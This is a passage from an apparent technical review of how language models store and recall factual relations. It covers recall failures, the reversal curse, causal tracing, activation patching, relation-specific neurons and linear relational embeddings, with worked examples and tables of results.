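| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

In fewer than 0.5% of cases, a fact was known without thinking even though the model had apparently not encoded it. The researchers attributed this to noise.

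Calderon and colleagues report in their August 2026 summary that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors. For the strongest models, a wrong answer about a Wikipedia fact is therefore usually poor evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

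The failures were concentrated on obscure facts and reversed questions, and thinking helped most with these. Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 to 12.5 points.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning mainly by letting a model recall facts it has already stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but failed to recall without it, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. This gap is evidence against the idea that the models infer the answers from other facts. The researchers concede that inference could produce some of the same pattern, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would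 need to infer it. They also reject the idea that thinking helps these models by making their answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right, because the answers became more consistent.

WikiProfile can't show which relation types have the most recall failures. Its facts are statements from running text, and some combine several relations, so they don't yield a separate score for a relation such as mother or capital. The facts also come only from Wikipedia, and the strict filter favours those that one clear question can capture.

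### Reversed questions

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often can't give A when asked about B. For example, a model may know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers have attributed this to training models to predict only the next token, to how training progresses, and to most text stating a link in only one direction.

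In WikiProfile, a reversed question asks for whichever of the two names comes first in the Wikipedia text. Twelve of the 13 models, all but Gemini-2.5-Flash, recalled fewer encoded facts on reversed questions. But on multiple-choice questions, nine models did better on the reversed versions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall. The multiple-choice results support this but don't prove it, because a model may rule out wrong options without having stored the reverse link. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing wrong options of the same type and on a similar theme.

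With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The reversal curse is therefore still measurable in strong models that answer immediately, but it is small when GPT-5 can think first.

The harder direction also varies between tests of the same relation. BERT-base did better when given a capital and asked for the country. In one East Asian language tested by Liu and colleagues, all nine newer models did better when given the country. Llama-8B scored 69.6% when given the country ("capital") and 50.9% when given the capital ("capital of"). The two directions may not cover the same places, so neither result is a clean measure of the reversal curse.

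### Which gaps have narrowed

The gap in recall between capitals and mothers shrank from 88 points in GPT-2 XL to 81 in GPT-J and to between 18 and 34 in LLaMA-13B, where the figure depends on how many capitals the researchers tested. Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because recall for a relation that starts near 100% has little room to improve, while recall for the others can still rise.

More recent open models follow the same pattern. In the results for that East Asian language, Google's Gemma 3 scored as follows on direct questions:

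| Relation | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 74.6% | 87.7% | 92.3% |
| Manufacturer | 65.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Capital | 36.6% | 63.7% | 75.3% |
| Capital of | 17.5% | 48.6% | 69.3% |
| Official language | 36.4% | 56.0% | 61.5% |

Native languages' lead over "capital of" fell from 57 points to 23. Official languages improved less and finished last, 31 points behind native languages. The percentages for manufacturers are all multiples of 1/35, so that relation apparently has only 35 facts. Its scores could easily be off by 10 points.

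Long lists and venue capacities are still hard to recall, at least for open models of up to 24 billion parameters. Land borders also require lists, but they are nearly solved, probably because most countries have few neighbours and all countries are well known. Obscure facts are still harder to recall than famous ones, even for Gemini-3-Pro with thinking.

Some of the remaining gaps between relations may also come from wording. Jang and colleagues taught a small model five relations almost equally well, then ended the familiar statements with a colon. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to 20.0% for capitals, 29.9% for founders and 52.2% for birth years.

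There is less evidence on how recall varies by relation in the largest commercial models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) analyses errors in factual statements generated by 20 models, including GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. Contradicted statements were most often about what kind of thing something is and where it is located, followed by dates of birth and death. These are error counts rather than rates, so a relation may rank high only because it appears often in the models' output.

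## Tracing how a model processes the relation

Accuracy scores show how well a model recalls each relation, but not whether it recalls them all in the same way. Researchers study this by looking inside open models for the parts that process each relation. They can fairly easily find a part from which the relation can be read, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, they change the part and check whether the answer changes. A part that affects the answer may still serve many relations. It is specific to one only if damaging it harms recall of that relation and leaves the others intact.

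### Three steps from question to answer

The standard account of recall has three steps. First, the model adds attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Then information about the relation reaches the last token of the question. Finally, attention heads pick out the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state and move it to the question's last token, where the model makes its prediction.

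The evidence for the first step comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they saved every hidden state. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which made the right answer, "Seattle", less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but put back a single hidden state from the first run. They measured the effect of the state $h$ as

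$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,h}(o) - P_*(o),$$

where $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the noisy run, and $P_{*,\,h}(o)$ is its probability once $h$ is back in place.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward networks contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. The researchers also changed facts by editing the weights of a single feed-forward layer. This works well, but it is weak evidence that the layer stores the fact, because Hase and colleagues later changed facts by editing other layers too.

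*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) studied all three steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers converted the subject's hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer, to see what the state contained. For the American footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks in GPT-2 XL lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

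For the second step, they blocked the last token from receiving information from chosen tokens over a few consecutive layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which state the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject, and this order held whether the question named the subject or the relation first.

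For the third step, they converted what attention adds to the last token into vocabulary scores. GPT-2 XL's answer ranked first in at least one layer in 68.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% for what feed-forward networks add. The same answers ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention selects the attribute rather than just copying the most prominent one.

This leaves almost a third of the answers with no visible extraction by attention. The sample is apparently the same set of 1,209 facts in which Saynova and colleagues judged many answers to rely on surface clues, so part of the evidence for the standard account may come from guessing.

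The first step also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the restoration experiment on 17 models. Early feed-forward networks had the largest effect in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers had the largest effect in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In follow-up tests, replacing the attention output in those layers with its noisy version hardly mattered, but setting it to zero did. The researchers trust the second test more because they think the first did not fully suppress attention.

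### Contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several contributions to each answer in Pythia-2.8B, rather than the single lookup that the three steps suggest. Because each part of the model adds to the hidden state, they could calculate how much each attention head contributes directly to the score of "Italy", and which words in the prompt that contribution comes from.

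In "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads draw mainly on "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others draw mainly on "country of" and raise "Italy", "Spain" and many other countries. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward networks at the last token also raise many countries at once. "Italy" ends up with the highest score because every source raises it, even though most would not produce it alone. The researchers compare this to a test for divisibility by 6 in which a number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and then 1.5 is subtracted from the total. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, although neither check is for divisibility by 6.

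The heads that draw on the subject do so whatever the question is. One still pushes the model towards "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The heads that draw on the relation hardly react to the subject and consistently favour some answers. For capitals, they favour certain cities whichever country the prompt names. This may be one source of the bias that templates show without a subject.

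Some relation heads serve more than one relation, including one that matters for both sports and countries. The evidence comes only from a small, handwritten set of prompts, and the researchers counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that in larger models, relation heads react more to the subject.

### Swapping hidden states between two questions

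Adding up contributions doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed. Activation patching tests this directly by replacing a hidden state in the model's run on one prompt with the state from the same place in its run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping states between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country finds the parts of the model that handle the relation, because nothing else differs. To find the parts that handle the subject, researchers can swap states between prompts that ask for the same relation, such as the city of the Colosseum and the city of the Louvre.

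In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal also changes the relation and the entity together. One prompt asks for the capital of France and the other for the official language of Japan. Agarwal replaces the last token's hidden state in the France prompt with the one from the Japan prompt. If the model still answers "Paris", the replacement had no effect. If it answers "French", the new state carried the relation, which the model then applied to France. If it answers "Japanese", the new state carried the finished answer to the Japan prompt.

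In all four models, pasting into the middle layers gives mostly "French"-type answers, while pasting into the late layers gives mostly "Japanese"-type ones. To measure the gap between these stages, Agarwal also changed the relation and the entity separately. The relation determines the answer from the layer where pasting the state from "official language of France" into "capital of France" gives "French". The entity determines it from the layer where pasting the state from "capital of Japan" gives "Tokyo". Each test requires more than 40% of the answers to switch at two consecutive tested layers.

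| Model | Layers | Relation in control from | Entity in control from | Gap | Gap with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation comes first at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. Agarwal tested only every other layer, so the layer numbers are approximate.

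The simpler swap cannot distinguish a state that carries only the relation from one that already contains the answer, such as "French" in a state from "official language of France". The wrong-entity control can, because it takes the state from the question about Japan, where a finished answer would be "Japanese". At each model's best middle layer, the relation alone carried over in 79–86% of cases and the finished answer in at most 11%.

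In the early layers, the model has information about the country, but not yet at the last token. When Agarwal replaced the country's hidden state with another country's ("France" with "Japan"), the answer changed in 90–100% of cases in the early layers, compared with about 2.4% when the last token's state was replaced. In the late layers this reversed, with 2–4% for the country and 88–97% for the last token. The last token may receive the answer rather than the country, since the late states in the two-way swap produce "Japanese" and not "Tokyo". That would fit the standard account, in which attention moves the attribute.

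Only three of the eight families of prompts are factual: capitals, official languages and chemical symbols. The others ask for past tenses, present participles, plurals, comparatives and opposites. Testing when the model processes the relation requires two different questions about the same item, and only countries, verbs and adjectives have two. So capitals and official languages, with 33 prompts each, are apparently the only facts in that half of the experiment.

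Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) provide broader evidence in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, using ten relations, nearly all factual, including currencies, religions, musicians' instruments and the makers of products. In a model with 32 layers, they replaced the last token's states with those from another question, in every layer up to a cut-off. With the cut-off between layers 9 and 17, the model applied the other question's relation to the original subject in 82–91% of cases, depending on the relation. With a later cut-off, it gave the other question's answer in 87–98%. Because the results were similar across the ten relations, the order of the steps is unlikely to explain why models recall some relations better than others. However, the researchers used only facts that the model could recall, so failed recall might look different.

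In a second experiment, they did find a difference between relations. They inserted the state for a relation into a prompt that contained only a subject, such as "Given France,". For most relations, the model was about as accurate as with the full question, but it was clearly less accurate for constellations and chief executives. For these two relations, a single inserted state may not carry all the information in the question.

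Patching shows a causal effect only on the prompts tested, and a state that switches the answer may not be the only one that can. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two parts that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring only one has no effect. If either is enough, disabling one has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the disabled part plays no role. Backup parts cause the same problem in real models. In one study they cite, other parts made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed.

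### Neurons that respond to one relation

Patching an entire hidden state can't show which parts of the network handle the relation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons specific to a relation in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They took the 12 relations in the 47-relation set that have more than 300 facts and set aside 50 facts from each for testing. To find the neurons, they used the remaining facts that the model recalled. They combined each relation's prompts, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", with four times as many prompts about other relations.

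They then scored each neuron in the feed-forward networks by how well its output separates the two groups. If all the prompts are ranked by the neuron's output, from highest to lowest, its average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i}{r_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts about the relation and $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th of them. A neuron that ranks all of these prompts first scores 1. If its output has nothing to do with the relation, it scores about 0.2, because a fifth of the prompts are about the relation. The researchers called the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons relation-specific. In the 7B model, that is 0.36% of the 835,584 candidates. Most of the selected neurons are in the middle layers.

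To test the effect of these 3,000 neurons, Liu and colleagues set their output to zero and asked the models about the 50 facts held back earlier. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations in both models, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons hardly changed it. It fell to zero only for the country of a landmark in the 13B model. Relations also differed in how many neurons had to be switched off to reduce accuracy. In the 7B model, switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and the drop for musicians' instruments was similar. For occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after the researchers had switched off 50,000.

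The test facts had different subjects from the facts used to find the neurons, so the drop can't come from deleting facts about particular people or stars. But many stars share a constellation, and some of the neurons may promote the names of constellations in general rather than detect the question.

All the prompts for a relation also share a template, so a neuron could be responding to the template's wording rather than to the relation. Translating the prompts partly checks for this. The researchers identified the neurons using English prompts, but switching them off also lowered accuracy on most relations in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. One of the exceptions was in the 13B model, where switching off the neurons for a landmark's country wiped out accuracy in English but not in German.

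The neurons seem to work together rather than each handling its own facts. The researchers looked at 103 test facts that the 7B model recalled with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, just 25 of the 103 answers became wrong. The first 1,000 neurons, left on in this test, may have acted as backups.

The sets of neurons for different relations also overlap. In the 7B model, "mother" and "father" share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, while two random sets of that size would share about 11. But these two relations also share many subjects, mostly celebrities, so some of the shared neurons may respond to the people rather than to parenthood. "Occupation" and "position played in a sport" share almost no subjects but still have 297 neurons in common, far more than chance would produce.

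Switching off the neurons for one relation can lower accuracy on another. Switching off those for "father" lowered accuracy on "mother". Switching off those for an athlete's sport lowered accuracy on the athlete's position in both models, but switching off the position neurons did not lower accuracy on the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position.

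Accuracy on some relations rose instead. In the 7B model, accuracy on "mother" rose when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. In both models, accuracy on company headquarters rose slightly without the neurons for chief executives. The researchers conclude that neurons for one relation can interfere with another. This is plausible but hard to establish with 50 test facts, because one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. They also report each change relative to the original accuracy, so a few extra correct answers look like a big gain if the model recalls the relation poorly. With 132 comparisons between different relations in each model, some gains would occur by chance.

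Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country raised accuracy on its continent in the 7B model but lowered it in the 13B model. Since both models learned from the same data, these neurons and their side effects seem to depend on the particular model rather than on the relation itself.

### Reading the relation from attention heads

Attention heads bring the relation to the last token, so their output is another place to look for it. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. They gave four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a sentence with two names blanked out, then had them write it out in full. The probe took as input the attention heads' output just before the object's name, when the model had been given the rest of the sentence but not the answer.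 For each relation, it used the 3,000 most informative numbers from that output, selected by average precision as in the study of neurons.

When trained on five examples of each of five relations, the probe identified the correct relation in 90–91% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. With only one example per relation, accuracy was 38–43%. The probe was more accurate with the heads' separate contributions than with the combined output of the attention layer, which gave 75–87%. Accuracy was just 65% when the probe used only what each head took from the last token of the first name in the sentence. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from other words, which fits the idea that the model takes the relation from the words that express it.

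A harder test with 16 relations gave average F1 scores between 67% and 72%, with large differences between relations. For Llama-3.1-8B, some of the scores were:

| Relation | F1 | Average number of Wikidata relations between the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| Original language of a film or show | 90.3% | 1.0 |
| Sport | 76.1% | 1.0 |
| Child | 47.6% | 2.0 |
| Mother | 46.5% | 2.0 |
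| Spouse | 40.7% | 2.0 |
| Part of | 39.8% | 1.7 |

This probe's precision fell as the answer range and the number of links between each pair rose. Family relations average about two links, probably because Wikidata also records them in reverse, listing a person as their mother's child. The low scores for "mother", "child" and "spouse" would make sense if the probe often classified one family relation as another.

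Precision was also higher when the example sentences for a relation resembled each other and when the probe relied on fewer attention heads. These properties can occur together. The constellation relation, for instance, has few possible answers, similar example sentences and a single link per pair. Popovič and Färber acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that separating the explanations would require controlled experiments.

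A probe shows only that a signal can be read from the model. Finding the relation there is not surprising, because the sentence states it and classifiers built for the purpose identify it from the text with more than 97% accuracy. The probe might be responding to telltale words, such as "bridge" when the relation is what a bridge crosses, though Popovič and Färber found that only 5–8% of its errors clearly fit this pattern. They didn't change the signal to see whether the model's answers depend on it.

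A model also does not necessarily recall a relation well just because a probe can read it. The constellation relation had the highest probe score, but it was among the few for which pasting in the relation state worked poorly in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and OPT-13b answered only 32% of its questions correctly in KAMEL. These results come from different models, but they suggest that recognising the question is not the hard part of this relation.

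### Shared parts and separate ones

Of the methods so far, only switching off neurons tests whether part of a model is specific to one relation, and its results are mixed. On average, other relations lost little accuracy until between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons were off, but some pairs of relations strongly affected each other.

How much two circuits overlap may depend on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits, the sets of parts that matter most for a task, across tasks such as addition and Boolean logic. It measures overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, overlap was at least 0.62 in Google's Gemma 2 models with one of the two search methods. In most cases, disabling a task's own circuit harmed performance about as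 much as disabling another task's. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped by no more than 0.19, except for two closely related tests. By the same measure, the neurons that Liu and colleagues found overlap by 0.05 for "occupation" and "sports position" but by 0.52 for "mother" and "father".

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports something similar for attention heads, though it studies how distracting text in a prompt affects the answer rather than plain recall. Searches for the heads involved in a particular relation returned different lists, but a common group that serves relations in general kept appearing. The lists also included heads that serve a family of related relations and heads that serve only one. A search that covers one relation at a time can't tell these groups apart, so all the heads it finds look specific to that relation.

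Evidence also suggests that models keep relations separate enough for one to be swapped for another. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that suppressed the internal features for the relation in a question and strengthened those for another. In 23–98% of cases, the model then answered for the other relation, for example by giving a country's currency instead of its language. Changing the answer this way is stronger evidence than detecting the relation in the model's activations, but at the low end of that range, the swap failed in most cases.

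A shared mechanism could still give different answers for different relations if it takes the relation as an input. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random facts. They then gave the subjects new starting vectors that encoded entirely new facts and left the feed-forward network unchanged. The network still selected the right attributes, so it was acting as a general selector and the facts were in the subjects' vectors. A one-layer model shows only that this design is possible. If larger models work similarly, poor recall of mothers more likely comes from what the person's hidden state contains than from a faulty mechanism for the relation "mother of".

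## Testing whether a relation can be read out by a linear map

The hidden state at a person's name may hold many facts, and the model must pick out the one requested. For some relations, one matrix and one offset reproduce most of the results of this step, but for others, such as a company's chief executive, they fail. Some researchers take this as a sign that models recall relations in more than one way.

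### From family trees to language models

The idea is older than transformers. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000), Paccanaro and Hinton represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. For example, multiplying a person's vector by the matrix for "mother" should give a vector close to that of the person's mother. The method learned both the vectors and the matrices from pairs of related concepts. On a task about family relationships, it learned quickly and generalised well.

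Hernandez and colleagues applied the idea to trained language models, using their existing hidden states as the vectors. They asked whether a model behaves as if it used one matrix per relation. Their version adds an offset, which makes the map affine, but most researchers call it linear and have kept the name linear relational embedding (LRE).

### Deriving the map

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the hidden state at "Davis", the last token of the subject, after some layer $\ell$. Let $o$ be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model does in between is a function $o = F(s)$, which also depends on the words that express the relation. $F$ is not linear, but close to any one subject $s_0$ a linear function approximates it:

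$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s_0)\,(s - s_0).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $o$ changes when the $j$-th number in $s$ changes. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so $J$ has almost 17 million entries. Software can compute them from the model's weights without training.

An approximation around Miles Davis may be poor for other musicians, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight example subjects $s_1, \dots, s_8$:

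$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J(s_i), \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big[F(s_i) - J(s_i)\,s_i\big].$$

When they computed the slopes for one example, they put the other seven into the prompt with their answers, so that the model was more likely to give the right kind of answer. The finished map is

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b,$$

and the model's own final step turns the result into a score for every token.

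The factor $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating the size of the change, though $W$ gets the direction roughly right. When the researchers added up the true slopes along the line between two subjects, the real change was larger than $W$ implied, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capitals. They think the model's rescaling of hidden states contributes to this underestimate. For GPT-J they set $\beta$ to 2.25, and the map's average agreement with the model rose from 43% to 59%.

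A toy model whose hidden states have only two numbers makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose that $F(s_1, s_2) = (s_1^2, s_2^2)$, and that the two results are the scores of "trumpet" and "guitar". The Jacobian then has $2s_1$ and $2s_2$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two example musicians give:

| Musician | State $s$ | $F(s)$ | Diagonal of $J$ | $F(s) - Js$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 2, 4 | (−1, −4) |
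| Second | (3, 2) | (9, 4) | 6, 4 | (−9, −4) |
| Average | – | – | 4, 4 | (−5, −4) |

So $W$ multiplies both numbers by 4, and $b = (-5, -4)$. For a new musician with the state (2, 1.8), the model computes (4, 3.24) and answers "trumpet". With $\beta = 1$, the map gives $(8 - 5,\ 7.2 - 4) = (3, 3.2)$ and wrongly answers "guitar". With $\beta = 2.25$, it gives $(18 - 5,\ 16.2 - 4) = (13, 12.2)$ and answers "trumpet". The offset favours "guitar" by one point for every musician, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the part that depends on the musician. The scores are now far from the model's, but the answer depends only on their order.

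### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model put the same token first:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\arg\max_t D(F(s_i))_t = \arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s_i))_t\Big].$$

$D$ is the final step that scores the tokens $t$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Hernandez and colleagues counted only facts that the model recalls correctly, so a relation with poor recall, such as mothers in GPT-J, can still have a faithful map.

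A map can match the model without using any information about the subject. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject of a relation, yet it agreed with GPT-J in 17% of cases on average. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) notes the same risk when the model and the map both keep producing a relation's default token.

Rohweder and colleagues found an extreme case in OLMo-3-7B, where the maps for presidents' birth years and election years at first scored 100%. The model splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so both the model and the map were predicting only the space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Their 59% for universities is also suspect, because a map that always predicted "University", as OLMo does for most people in the relation, would score the same.

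As with any probe, even a genuinely faithful map may read something that the model doesn't use.

### The causality score

To check for this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose they want GPT-J to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They take a guitarist, Cat Stevens, with subject state $s'$ and answer state $o'$. If the map holds for both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset and leaves $o' - o = W(s' - s)$, with $\beta$ set to 1. The required change to Davis's state is therefore

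$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o).$$

They add $\Delta s$ to the state at "Davis" and let the rest of the model run as usual. The causality score is the share of edits after which the model's top token is the intended one, $t'$:

$$\text{causality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\arg\max_t D(F(s_i + \Delta s_i))_t = t'_i\Big].$$

In the toy model, a guitarist has the state (1, 3) and the scores (1, 9). Subtracting the trumpeter's scores gives (−3, 5.76), and dividing by 4 gives $\Delta s = (-0.75, 1.44)$. Adding $\Delta s$ to the trumpeter's state gives the edited state (1.25, 3.24). The model turns this into the scores (1.56, 10.5), so the answer changes to "guitar".

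Fully inverting $W$ doesn't work in a real model, because many directions in the subject's state barely affect the answer and the inverse would amplify the noise in them. The researchers therefore kept only the strongest directions, between 17 and 243 of GPT-J's 4,096, depending on the relation.

This test is less strict than faithfulness in one respect, because a roughly correct edit can be enough to rank the new answer first. It also doesn't check whether the edit has changed Davis's birthplace along with his instrument. But a good map can get a low causality score if attention has copied information about the original subject to later tokens before the edit. To allow for this, the researchers also replaced $s$ with $s'$ outright, which sets an upper limit on what an edit could achieve. For the relations they plotted, the edits came close to this limit.

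### Results by relation

Detailed scores are available for 46 of the 47 relations in GPT-J. Twenty-two of them, or 48%, have a faithfulness above 60%, and 31 are above 50%, a simple majority of subjects. The table adds the scores that Rohweder and colleagues measured in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model of similar size. They chose both the layer and $\beta$ separately for each relation, so their scores are not strictly comparable with GPT-J's.

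| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Native language | 30 | 65% | 87% | 92% |
| University attended | 69 | 64% | 91% | 59% |
| Occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% | 71% |
| Constellation of a star | 31 | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Maker of a product | 30 | 31% | 54% | 68% |
| Evolution of a Pokémon | 44 | 15% | 25% | 32% |
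| Mother | 962 | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| Father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

GPT-J's maps for some word relations are even more faithful than its map for capitals, with a faithfulness of 98% for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") and 95% for past tenses. In a separate comparison of templates, changing the wording had little effect. Faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87% across four wordings for capitals, and between 41% and 46% across three wordings for occupations.

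The linear map's most striking failure is on companies' chief executives, since GPT-J names at least 69 of them correctly. Hernandez and colleagues tried every layer, many sets of examples, and simpler methods of building a map, but none of these raised the score.

One of those simpler methods treated the subject's state as the answer state. Another added a fixed vector to it, which is related to the vector arithmetic that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found for capitals. A third fitted an ordinary linear regression to the eight examples. The LRE was more faithful than all three in each of the four categories of relation. It did far worse when the researchers applied it to the subject's starting vector instead of a later hidden state, so the map depends on attributes that the early layers add. The map worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, which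 suggests that the model adds these attributes before it has any information about the question.

Relations with high faithfulness also tend to have high causality, with a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. Part of this agreement comes from tuning. The researchers set $\beta$ to 2.25 because that value made the two measures agree best in GPT-J, and with $\beta = 1$ the correlation is only 0.58. They also chose each relation's layer to maximise causality, and the correlation fell to 0.74 when they maximised faithfulness instead.

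Causality is higher than faithfulness for all but two relations. The exceptions are comparatives, where both are above 90%, and constellations. A linear map predicts GPT-J's answer for 41% of the stars whose constellation the model recalls correctly, but edits based on that map succeed 27% of the time.

### Why late layers fail

The map also depends on the layer from which it reads the subject's state. For athletes' sports, faithfulness in GPT-J is high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapses. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state holds facts about the subject but must also help predict the next word, and that in later layers information for that prediction may displace the facts. As evidence, they report that faithfulness kept improving up to the late layers when they removed the words that express the relation, so that the prompts read "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger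 Federer tennis".

A simpler explanation fits both results. The experiments that swapped hidden states suggest that attention has already moved the attribute to the end of the prompt by the late layers. Changing the subject's state there hardly affects the answer, so the slopes in $J$ are close to zero and the map can't read out the sport, even if the state still contains it. Removing the relation words makes the subject's last token the end of the prompt, so the answer comes directly from that token's state and the slopes can't vanish. The comparison therefore doesn't show that late layers erase the facts.

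### The attribute lens

Each map turns a hidden state into an answer for one relation, so researchers can apply it to any hidden state, even one from a sentence that isn't about that relation. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. They applied it to GPT-J's hidden states for the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley is a former US senator who played basketball and studied at Princeton. The lens for sports gave a high score to basketball and the lens for universities gave one to Princeton, although the prompt mentions neither.

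They also used the lens to look for true answers when the prompt contained false ones. One set of 11,891 prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again. Another set of the same size stated the falsehood once and added "Repeat exactly". GPT-J gave the right answer for all these facts when the prompt contained no falsehood, but it ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time in the first set and 3% in the second. The lens, applied to the state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% and 63% of cases, and in the top three in 71% and 78%.

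For many of these facts, the falsehood does not remove the true answer from the subject's state. GPT-J's error arises later, probably when attention copies "Oslo" from the earlier sentence. These figures are averages over many relations, and a lens depends on how well its linear map fits the relation, so it would be of little use for finding a chief executive's name that the model has stored but doesn't output.

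### Properties rather than relations

A separate matrix for each relation suggests that the model has a separate operation for each. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They trained their maps instead of deriving them from Jacobians. They also call their score faithfulness, but they compared the maps' outputs with the true answers rather than the model's own.

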